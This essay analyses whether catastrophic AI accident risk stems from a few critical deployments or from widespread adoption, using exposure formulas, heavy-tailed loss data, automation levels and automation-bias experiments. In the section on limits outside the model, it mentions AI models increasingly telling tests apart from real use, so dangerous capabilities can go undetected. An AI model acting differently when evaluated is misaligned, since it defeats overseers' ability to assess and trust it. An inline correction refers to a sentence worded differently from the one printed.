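# Whether catastrophic AI accident risk depends on a few critical deployments or on widespread adoption

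## What it means for AI to be widespread or to sit in critical positions

Large numbers of people and firms can adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for everyday work. A few organisations can also install it where a single mistake could harm a whole country, whether or not anyone else uses it. How much each kind of use contributes to the risk of a catastrophic accident is an open question. By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, and the strongest systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

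A chatbot that several million office workers use to draft emails and summarise documents is widespread. It makes mistakes every day, most of which waste a few minutes, though occasionally one costs a firm a significant amount of money. A program in a missile-warning centre, where military officers watch satellite and radar data for signs of an attack, sits in a critical position, even if perhaps only a few dozen people ever use it. The program ranks incoming warnings so that the crew looks at the most threatening ones first. If it ranks a harmless event first during a crisis, the crew has minutes to find the mistake. A survey of AI use would count the chatbot several million times and the program at most once, but those counts wouldn't show which adds more to the risk of catastrophe.

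Most people would pick the program, and they may well be right, but it only produces a ranking. Officers still look at the data, other sensors may contradict it, and a more senior commander decides what to do. Some of the chatbot's users work for electricity companies and banks, where they may paste its output into a switching procedure or payment software.

The answer matters mainly because it affects how much time institutions have to adapt. If risk grows with adoption, slow adoption lets regulators learn from small failures before large ones become possible. If risk depends on a few positions, slow average adoption offers little protection. A country where hardly anyone uses AI at work could still use it in its warning centres. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay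 slow in high-consequence tasks in particular, but their analysis excludes military AI.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth of adoption is how many people, firms or tasks use AI across an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the social process that raises the level of use and may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. Breadth is the level of use that diffusion has reached at a given time. It counts all users equally, so an officer using AI in a warning centre adds no more to it than a clerk using a chatbot.

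Depth of deployment is how critical an AI system's position is and how much authority the system holds there. The closest idea in the literature comes from research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, look at a system's deployment context (what people use it for, and where), its affordances (what it can reach, such as the internet or an email account) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do). For example, a system may have the access it needs to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical scheme of criticality, access and permissions. Both publications apply these features to loss of control,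 but the same features also limit how much damage an ordinary error can do.

An AI system's authority may not match how critical its position is. The warning program is in an extremely critical position but has almost no formal authority. An AI system that pays invoices for office supplies without asking anyone has plenty of authority over something that hardly matters. A program that could open circuit breakers across a national grid by itself would have both a critical position and a lot of authority.

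A critical system is one whose failure can cause harm on a national scale or larger, such as nuclear command, a transmission grid or a payment system. This is narrower than "critical infrastructure" as most laws and policies define it. US law, as Stix and colleagues quote it, covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Governments turn such definitions into lists of sectors, which vary. The European Union's cybersecurity directive includes waste water and space, while the US list includes dams and the defence industrial base. Bengio and colleagues count AI development among their critical sectors.

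However, a sector is too coarse a unit for judging depth. A bank's marketing chatbot is deployed in a critical sector but performs no critical function. Stix and colleagues make the same point with two military systems, one that scans and transliterates archival documents and one that helps select targets. They consider only the targeting system a high-stakes deployment, although a count by sector would list both as "military".

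### What counts as a catastrophic accident

A catastrophic accident is an unintended event with harm on a national scale or larger. The phrase leaves open how much harm is enough, and published thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand or more:

- In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security counted a flood, an earthquake or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event once direct losses passed $100 million, according to Stix and colleagues.
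- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome.
- *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) speaks of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

The choice of threshold affects whether catastrophic risk depends on widespread adoption or on a few critical deployments. Suppose a faulty update to an office chatbot costs each of five million users $20 in lost time. The total is $100 million, which matches the lowest of these figures through widespread use alone. To reach $100 billion, the same fault would have to cost each user $20,000. Enough trivial errors can therefore add up to a catastrophe if the threshold is low, but if it is high, small errors have to interact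 with one another or reach a critical system to cause one.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI disaster" without numbers, as one that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This is broader than a catastrophic accident in one respect, because a disaster confined to a single town would qualify. But the coping test seems to exclude harms that are large only when many small losses are added together, which a dollar threshold could include. Five million people can cope with losing $20 each, but a country may be unable to cope with two weeks without electricity.

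*Correction: in the paragraph above, the garbled sentence beginning "But the test of coping" should read: "But the test of coping picks out something that a dollar figure misses."*

Accident risk excludes deliberate attacks. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as harms from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malice. A regional blackout is an accident if an AI grid controller causes it by misjudging demand, but misuse if an intruder tricks the controller into causing it. Breadth matters differently for the two risks. An attacker needs only access to a capable model, so misuse risk depends partly on how many people can get one, even if no critical system contains any AI. An accident requires an AI system that is already in use and whose errors can affect something.

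Negligence, for one, blurs the border between accident and misuse. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between the two. The researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage fits the definition above, which depends on whether the harm was intended, not on whether anyone is to blame.

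Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from accidents because, they argue, a misaligned system works as designed but the design was wrong. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under malfunctions. Here, harm from misalignment counts as an accident if no person intended it.

AI can contribute to harm without malfunctioning or being misused, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. For example, better data analysis might let one state track another's missile submarines, and the second state might then escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them. This would not be an accident, because the escalation would be deliberate, but AI would still have made war more likely.

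These distinctions also affect how useful published figures are. The OECD definition of an AI incident includes intentional misuse, so incident counts based on it cover more than accidents. Perset and Aranda also class near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents, so incident counts leave out much of the evidence on catastrophes. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks rank high among its concerns, so that result does not isolate the risk of accidents.

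### From fixed rules to agents

The missile-warning program could be any of several different kinds of software. One kind is fixed-rule automation, in which programmers write the rules in advance, such as a rule that opens a breaker when the current on a line exceeds a set limit. An engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do with a given input, although this gets hard once thousands of rules interact.

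With machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs fit the examples. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a step up a "ladder of generality", because programmers no longer have to devise the logic for each new task. A model that does one job, such as sorting sensor readings into missiles and everything else, is narrow AI. Developers don't write the rule that such a model follows, and it may differ from the one they wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, a problem that its performance in training would not have revealed.

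General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task. Its best-known form is the large language model, which can summarise a report, write code or answer questions after training on huge amounts of text. An AI agent can also use tools, create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. One warning centre could combine fixed thresholds on the sensors, a trained classifier behind them and a language model that writes the summary for the crew.

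General-purpose AI has a short history in critical positions, so much of the evidence comes from older automation. That evidence is relevant because much of what turns a fault into a catastrophe lies outside the software. For example, officers who receive a false warning have the same few minutes to respond whether a fixed threshold or a neural network produced it. Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in high-stakes settings but do more harm there, and that the complexity of these settings and the limited time to respond help malfunctions escalate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can hold a consequential role without outperforming people at everything, but adds that this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential disaster.

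The people who oversee automated systems have not changed much either. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an AI-assisted annotation task and were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. The result gives some reason to think that lessons about operators and older machines still apply, although annotating data is very different from keeping watch in a warning centre.

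The analogy is less useful for estimating how often failures will happen. According to Bengio and colleagues, even the developers of general-purpose models often cannot explain a model's behaviour, anticipate its specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. The failure rate of a rule-based system is therefore a poor guide to that of its replacement, which could be higher or lower. A trained classifier might correctly dismiss a harmless event that a crude threshold would have flagged, but it might also misread something that no engineer thought to test.

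The comparison is weakest for AI agents. They act without waiting for a person to review their output, which leaves fewer chances to intervene, and errors can pass from one agent to another. Agents built on the same model may also fail together, though Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of this so far in deployed systems. They say it is unclear whether earlier research on software agents' reliability applies to agents that run on language models. A protective relay can wrongly open a breaker or wrongly leave it closed, and engineers have decades of experience with both mistakes. An agent with access to control-room software can do whatever its permissions allow, and there is no comparable record for estimating how often it would do the wrong thing.

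## The argument that a few deployments carry most of the catastrophic risk

A single sum can put the office chatbot and the missile-warning program on the same scale. Consequence-weighted exposure is the chance that each AI deployment fails, multiplied by the harm a failure would do, and added up over all deployments:

exposure = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

A deployment is one AI system in one position, so a model that runs in both a bank and a control room counts twice. Each p is the probability that a deployment does harm within a set period, usually a year. It is lower than the software's error rate because backups and operators catch some errors. Each h is the size of the harm, in dollars, lives or some other unit. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor separates inherent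 risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after safeguards and is the figure the formula requires.

Adding up the expected harm from each deployment gives the total expected harm, even if deployments tend to fail together, because expected values can be added without assuming independence. This no longer works if two failures do more harm when they happen at the same time than they would separately.

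### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a million office deployments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and each failure costs $10,000. About 10,000 fail in a typical year, for an expected annual loss of $100 million. Now suppose that one grid deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and that a failure there costs $100 billion. Its expected annual loss is also $100 million.

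Annual losses from the office deployments and the grid deployment follow very different patterns. If the office failures are independent, their total cost is almost always within 3% of $100 million a year. The grid deployment loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the other one. Only the grid deployment can cause a $100 billion loss, because even if all million office deployments failed on the same day, the loss would be $10 billion.

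Doubling office use adds as much to the expected loss as a second, independent grid deployment would, but only the grid deployment changes the chance of catastrophe:

| Deployments in use | Expected annual loss | Chance of a $100 billion event in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million office, 1 grid | $200 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 million office, 1 grid | $300 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million office, 2 grid | $300 million | about 1 in 500 |

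A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 3% over 30 years. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) calls this build-up "accrued risk".

### Expected loss and the chance of catastrophe

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) argues that the common definition of risk as probability times consequence is misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The paper instead defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence, and plots it as a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage. The office and grid deployments have the same average damage but very different curves.

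The average is useful when accidents are frequent. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, point out that authorities can plan hospital capacity around the expected number of traffic accidents, because the real number will be close to it. But for a very rare disaster, the expected value is an outcome that never happens. The grid deployment's annual loss has a standard deviation of about $3.2 billion, roughly 32 times its expected loss. Beninson and Lindell report that most authors would give large consequences extra weight at very low probabilities, for instance by raising the consequence to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.1, the grid deployment would count about five times as much as all the office deployments together. How much extra weight to give is a value judgment.

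The difference matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that large losses are not much rarer than moderate ones. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but nuclear accident losses and blackout sizes have heavy tails. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, put a dollar value on 174 nuclear accidents, counting each death as $6 million, and found that Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total. For accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the probability of a loss of at least S falls roughly in proportion to 1/S^0.55, so a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times rarer. With a tail this heavy, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average in any real dataset depends mostly on its largest event.

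A chain of failing barriers is enough to produce such a tail. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, model an accident as a series of safety barriers, each of which multiplies the damage if it fails. If each barrier fails half the time and each failure triples the damage, tripling the size of a loss only halves its probability. This gives an exponent of about 0.63, close to the values in the nuclear data.

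Safety work can reduce ordinary accidents without making the tail of the loss distribution lighter. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median loss from a nuclear accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail grew heavier. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the drop. Sornette and colleagues, using an earlier set of 99 events, found that incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl but, unlike Wheatley and colleagues, found no significant change in the tail.

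Whether AI losses follow this pattern is unknown. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, estimate that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period the worst individual cases became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. This is some evidence that the tail is thickening, but these cases are far less severe than a national catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the tails of the loss distributions for AI disasters in infrastructure, energy and the military as unknown. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a toy model to show how a heavy tail could arise if losses jump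 once some property of a system crosses a threshold, but the model assumes that this jump occurs.

### The four premises

The argument that a few deployments carry most of the catastrophic risk needs four premises:

1. A small number of positions account for most of the national-scale harm that AI failures could do.
2. AI systems in those positions do not fail so rarely that their reliability cancels out the greater harm.
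3. AI systems in those positions have enough effective authority to cause an accident or to fail to stop one.
4. The number of such positions does not track general adoption.

The US government already acts as if harm is concentrated. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has begun to identify "systemically important entities", whose disruption could cascade into nationally significant damage, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The strongest objection is that some catastrophes may not start anywhere critical. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a highly optimised supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops that collapse the whole system. Each deployment in that chain would have a small h, so the formula would understate the danger. Many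 ordinary deployments could also fail at once because they share a supplier, though it seems fair to count that supplier as a critical position.

Past disasters could help test this argument. Investigators could trace national-scale failures back to their origins and check whether they began at, or had to pass through, sites that an expert would have listed as critical beforehand. If many of them did neither, relying on a short list of critical positions would make people feel safer than they are.

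High reliability could in principle offset the greater harm of a grid failure, but it would have to be extraordinary. To match the expected loss of one office deployment in the example, $100 a year, the grid deployment could fail only once in a billion years. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A grid system that ran continuously and met the same hourly standard would fail about once in 114,000 years. Its expected loss would then be under $1 million a year, less than 1% of the office total, but it would still be the only possible source of a $100 billion event. High reliability therefore weakens a claim about expected loss more than one about catastrophe.

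General-purpose agents are far below that standard. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured, among other things, whether an agent got the same result when it repeated a task or received reworded instructions. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, despite gains in capability. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five best models completed 92.9% of tasks under ordinary conditions but only 46.3% when the researchers added hazards to the environment.

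But these are benchmark results, and a competent grid operator wouldn't connect an agent to its breakers without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say that unreliability hampers the deployment of agents in many contexts, which suggests that some of the least reliable agents never reach critical positions. The systems are also improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models succeeded more consistently across repeated attempts on every benchmark except a medical one. This objection is serious, because a benchmark score is very weak evidence about p in a position with backups, restricted permissions and trained staff.

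Nuclear power's record is a reason not to rely too heavily on those protections. Its engineers estimated that reactor cores would be damaged at most once in 10,000 reactor-years, which implied about one such event in the industry's history up to 2011, but Sornette and colleagues count three to five. They also found that standard risk models underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar losses about a hundredfold, although they warn that statistics on so few major accidents are unreliable. Operating records would be better evidence than benchmarks or models, but failures alone accumulate too slowly. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 years, an operator would need about 3,000 system-years without a failure. So the evidence would have to come from near misses and from tests of the backups, which can break without anyone noticing until an emergency.

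An unreliable AI system does little harm if nobody relies on it. A system's nominal authority is the decision rights it has on paper, while its effective authority is the influence it has in practice, given how much time and information people have to check it. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose assessing AI in nuclear command with event trees, which multiply the probabilities of each step towards an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program produces false threat data once in ten years. Redundant systems miss one in 100 of these errors, the crew misses one in ten of those, and leaders act on one in 1,000 of the errors that reach them. The chance of an accidental launch by this route is 1 in 10 million a year. If the crew comes to trust the program and misses half the errors instead of a tenth, the program's effective authority grows and the risk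 is five times as high, although the officers keep all their decision rights.

According to a Federation of American Scientists workshop report (FAS 2025), participants broadly agreed that AI is already used in parts of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems by which a state detects attack and directs its nuclear forces. The main uses are early warning and signal processing. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that such tools may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. However, a presenter at the workshops described many expected uses, such as logistics and predictive maintenance, as low risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a claim of existential disaster needs a credible pathway that takes account of safeguards, surviving capacity and chances of recovery. It is reasonable to ask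 the same of claims about smaller catastrophes. Trainers could gather some of this evidence by running exercises in which crews receive wrong AI outputs under realistic time pressure, and recording how often the crews catch them.

Growth in general adoption may be a poor measure of the risk from a few critical deployments. US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Department of Defense from that count, so the total could double again without any change in a missile-warning centre. Most of the reported uses were also still pilots or at an earlier stage, according to the news site FedScoop.

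Still, general adoption and critical deployment could easily have the same causes. Cheaper models and a larger pool of trained staff make AI more attractive to both office managers and grid operators. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to push AI into higher-stakes uses, with wider permissions. If they are right, widespread adoption could be an early warning of critical deployment, even though the harm would still come from a few positions. Comparing adoption surveys with registers of critical deployments over several years, across many countries, would show how closely the two are correlated. This premise seems the easiest of the four to weaken without defeating the argument, because a moderate correlation would still leave adoption figures a poor guide to how many critical positions AI occupies.

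### When AI replaces something worse

Suppose that human operators with older software previously ran the same part of the grid, with a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $100 billion failure. Their expected loss was $200 million a year. The AI system has halved the chance of failure, which halves the expected loss to $100 million. Under the exposure formula, that $100 million still counts against the AI system, but removing the system for that reason would double the risk.

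Risk relative to the baseline corrects for this. For each position, it subtracts the exposure of the system that the AI replaced:

relative risk = (p of the AI × h of the AI) − (p of the old system × h of the old system)

The result here is minus $100 million a year. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about nuclear power. Critics had rejected a reactor safety study because no analysis can list every possible accident. Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative to building reactors would also need a risk analysis, which would be incomplete for the same reason. Human operators also fail in ways nobody has thought to list.

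*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces. It recommends judging AI's risks within a country's wider nuclear posture and using AI to strengthen human oversight. For example, a program that compares radar and satellite data could catch a false alarm that a tired crew would have reported as real.

However, an improvement on the old system may still be too dangerous. Saltini and Pan suggest that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use, and that states might keep the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. An AI system that cut the annual chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would meet the first standard but miss the second by a factor of ten, so the whole arrangement would need further changes.

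Comparing averages can also hide a higher risk of extreme losses. If the old system caused a $10 billion failure once in 100 years and the AI causes a $100 billion failure once in 1,000 years, both lose an average of $100 million a year. Accidents have become ten times rarer, but a $100 billion loss is now possible. A fair comparison needs to show how likely losses of each size are under both systems.

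Most of the argument holds even if the AI might be safer than what it replaced. In the grid example, one replacement in one control room changed the chance of catastrophe, while a million extra office deployments did not. But the presence of AI in a critical position does not show that AI has made that position more dangerous. To show that, an analyst also needs the old system's failure rate, which may be as uncertain as the AI's if the old system rarely failed.

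## How much authority an AI system holds, from advice to automatic control

An AI system that suggests closing a valve usually adds less risk than one that closes the valve itself. Engineers have graded systems by how much they automate since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from entirely manual work to a machine that does everything without consulting anyone. The table applies the usual condensed version of this scale to a hypothetical alarm aid in a chemical plant where a reactor has started to overheat.

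| Level | What the computer does | The alarm aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The operator reads the gauges and sets the valves by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every response, from more cooling to a full shutdown |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shortlists two responses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends cutting the flow of raw material |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Cuts the flow once the operator presses a button |
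| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | Cuts the flow after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs | Cuts the flow and reports it at once |
| 8 | Acts, and informs if asked | Cuts the flow and records it in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs if it decides to | Cuts the flow and reports only what it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | Runs the reactor with no way for the operator to step in |

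Levels 2 to 4 describe an advisory tool, which informs or recommends while a person decides and acts. At level 5 the computer acts, but only with approval. Closed-loop control begins at level 6. It means that a system senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action. If an operator at that level has 30 seconds to veto an action but is on the phone the whole time, the system goes ahead as if they had agreed.

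In policy debates, people more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until a person acts or approves, as at levels 1 to 5. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This fits level 6, and also level 7 if the operator still has time to reverse the action. Humans are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in time.

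The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, uses "out of the loop" to describe a loss of attention. Users who have to spend a lot of effort adjusting or monitoring the automation lose track of minute-to-minute operations, even though they may still be formally in command. This is especially dangerous when something needs fixing quickly.

Higher levels are not always more dangerous. The FAA standard says that automation should not be able to overrule its user unless the user has too little time to decide. Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants follow similar reasoning. If pressure passes a fixed limit, they stop the process without human approval, because the vessel might burst before anyone had read the alarm. But engineers can test one fixed rule far more thoroughly than a trained model, so level 7 could be reckless for the model even if it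 is sensible for the rule.

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose the overheating reactor sets off 300 alarms in ten minutes. The aid hides 290 as duplicates or side effects and shows the operator the other ten, along with a diagnosis that a cooling pump has probably failed. It doesn't recommend or carry out any action, so its automation is high for the first two functions and absent for the last two. If the aid hid the alarm that mattered, the operator can still choose any response but will probably choose the wrong one. The missile-warning program that ranks incoming warnings is automated in much the same way.

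### Nominal and effective authority

At level 5, the alarm aid has little nominal authority because it cannot act without the operator's approval. Its effective authority could be far greater if the operator has too little time to check its recommendations.

Suppose that the operator can spend 120 minutes of each shift reviewing recommendations. A proper check, which means comparing independent gauges and perhaps calling a colleague on the plant floor, takes six minutes and catches 90% of wrong recommendations. The operator approves everything else unchecked. The aid is wrong 2% of the time. The share of wrong recommendations that the plant carries out is then:

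share carried out = 1 − (0.9 × share properly checked)

| Recommendations per shift | Review time for each | Share properly checked | Share of wrong recommendations carried out | Wrong actions per shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 100% | 10% | 0.04 |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 50% | 55% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 72 seconds | 20% | 82% | 1.64 |
| 400 | 18 seconds | 5% | 95.5% | 7.64 |

The aid's nominal authority and error rate are the same in every row. But 20 times as many recommendations lead to about 190 times as many wrong actions, because the operator's checks cover a smaller share of the work. At 400 recommendations a shift, the plant is close to closed-loop control, even though a person still carries out each action.

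A sensible operator would do better than this by checking the strangest or most dangerous recommendations first, but that helps only if wrong recommendations look strange. The operator could also reject whatever there was no time to check, which would reduce the aid's effective authority to almost nothing. But at 400 recommendations a shift, that would mean rejecting about 372 correct ones, and the aid would be of little use to the plant.

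Extra time doesn't help operators who lack independent information. If the aid's screen is their only view of the reactor, an hour of review may reveal nothing. Operators also need skills, which can fade. The FAA standard rules out systems that depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has worn down, that people can no longer recover from an emergency by hand. Over several years, an aid could therefore gain effective authority even if nobody changes its software or permissions.

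### Experiments on automation bias

The operator in that calculation errs only for lack of time, but real people also follow wrong advice when they could have checked it. In the best-known experiment, a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

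Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although their gauges showed that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students thought that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Those who thought the aid was there to take over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have known that the aid could be wrong but still left the checking to it.

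Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire to look for. Afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never been there. An investigator who relies on operators' accounts may therefore overestimate how much the operators checked.

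More recent experiments use military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile after looking at it for seven or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, but a lot seems to make them less willing. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and 16% among those who knew the most.

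These figures measure how often participants switched their answers. A switch could be a mistake or a correction, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is a weak guide to how trained operators would behave.

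Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description hardly affected how often the public switched.

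That looks like better judgment, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may be responsible, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The cadets also took the test in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI tools than the public had when it took the test in 2022. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

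Both aircraft experiments used short verdicts from a simulated adviser. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer and replies to questions. An operator could expose a weak diagnosis by questioning the model, or could find a fluent explanation so convincing that checking seems unnecessary. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output, which makes the second outcome more likely. Checking a long written argument also takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, and in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort.

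### Reducing the bias

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could check the aid. Others were told they must check it. A third group was also told about automation bias and the errors it causes. Students with the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those who had learned about the bias followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students to check everything without explaining the bias made no significant difference.

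Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. A second person may not be an independent safeguard, since both people may be relying on the same screen. Operators can learn to question an alarm more easily than to notice that one is missing, and teaching people about the bias did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

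The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis done after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be both more careful and more likely to feel accountable.

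*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviews research suggesting that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For the alarm aid, this could mean showing the raw temperature readings beside the diagnosis, or asking the operator for a diagnosis before revealing the aid's own. The second design takes time that an operator with 400 recommendations does not have. The paper calls for changes to organisational processes as well as to training and design. An obvious organisational change would be to cap the number of recommendations per operator.

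Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the alarm aid's error rate, but operators relax and let through 80% of its errors instead of 40%. The number of wrong actions stays the same, although a plant that measured only the model's accuracy would record a large improvement in safety.

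### Limits outside the model

A plant can also limit what the aid can do. Stix and colleagues grade three features that all lie outside the model (deployment context, affordances and permissions), because researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Keeping the aid off the network limits the damage whether or not the tests were accurate.

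To assess deployment context, Stix and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the setting and the use are high-stakes, then examining how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those without AI. For example, an AI aid for a reactor's alarms might look harmless on its own, but if the reactor shares its cooling water with two others, a failure could affect them too.

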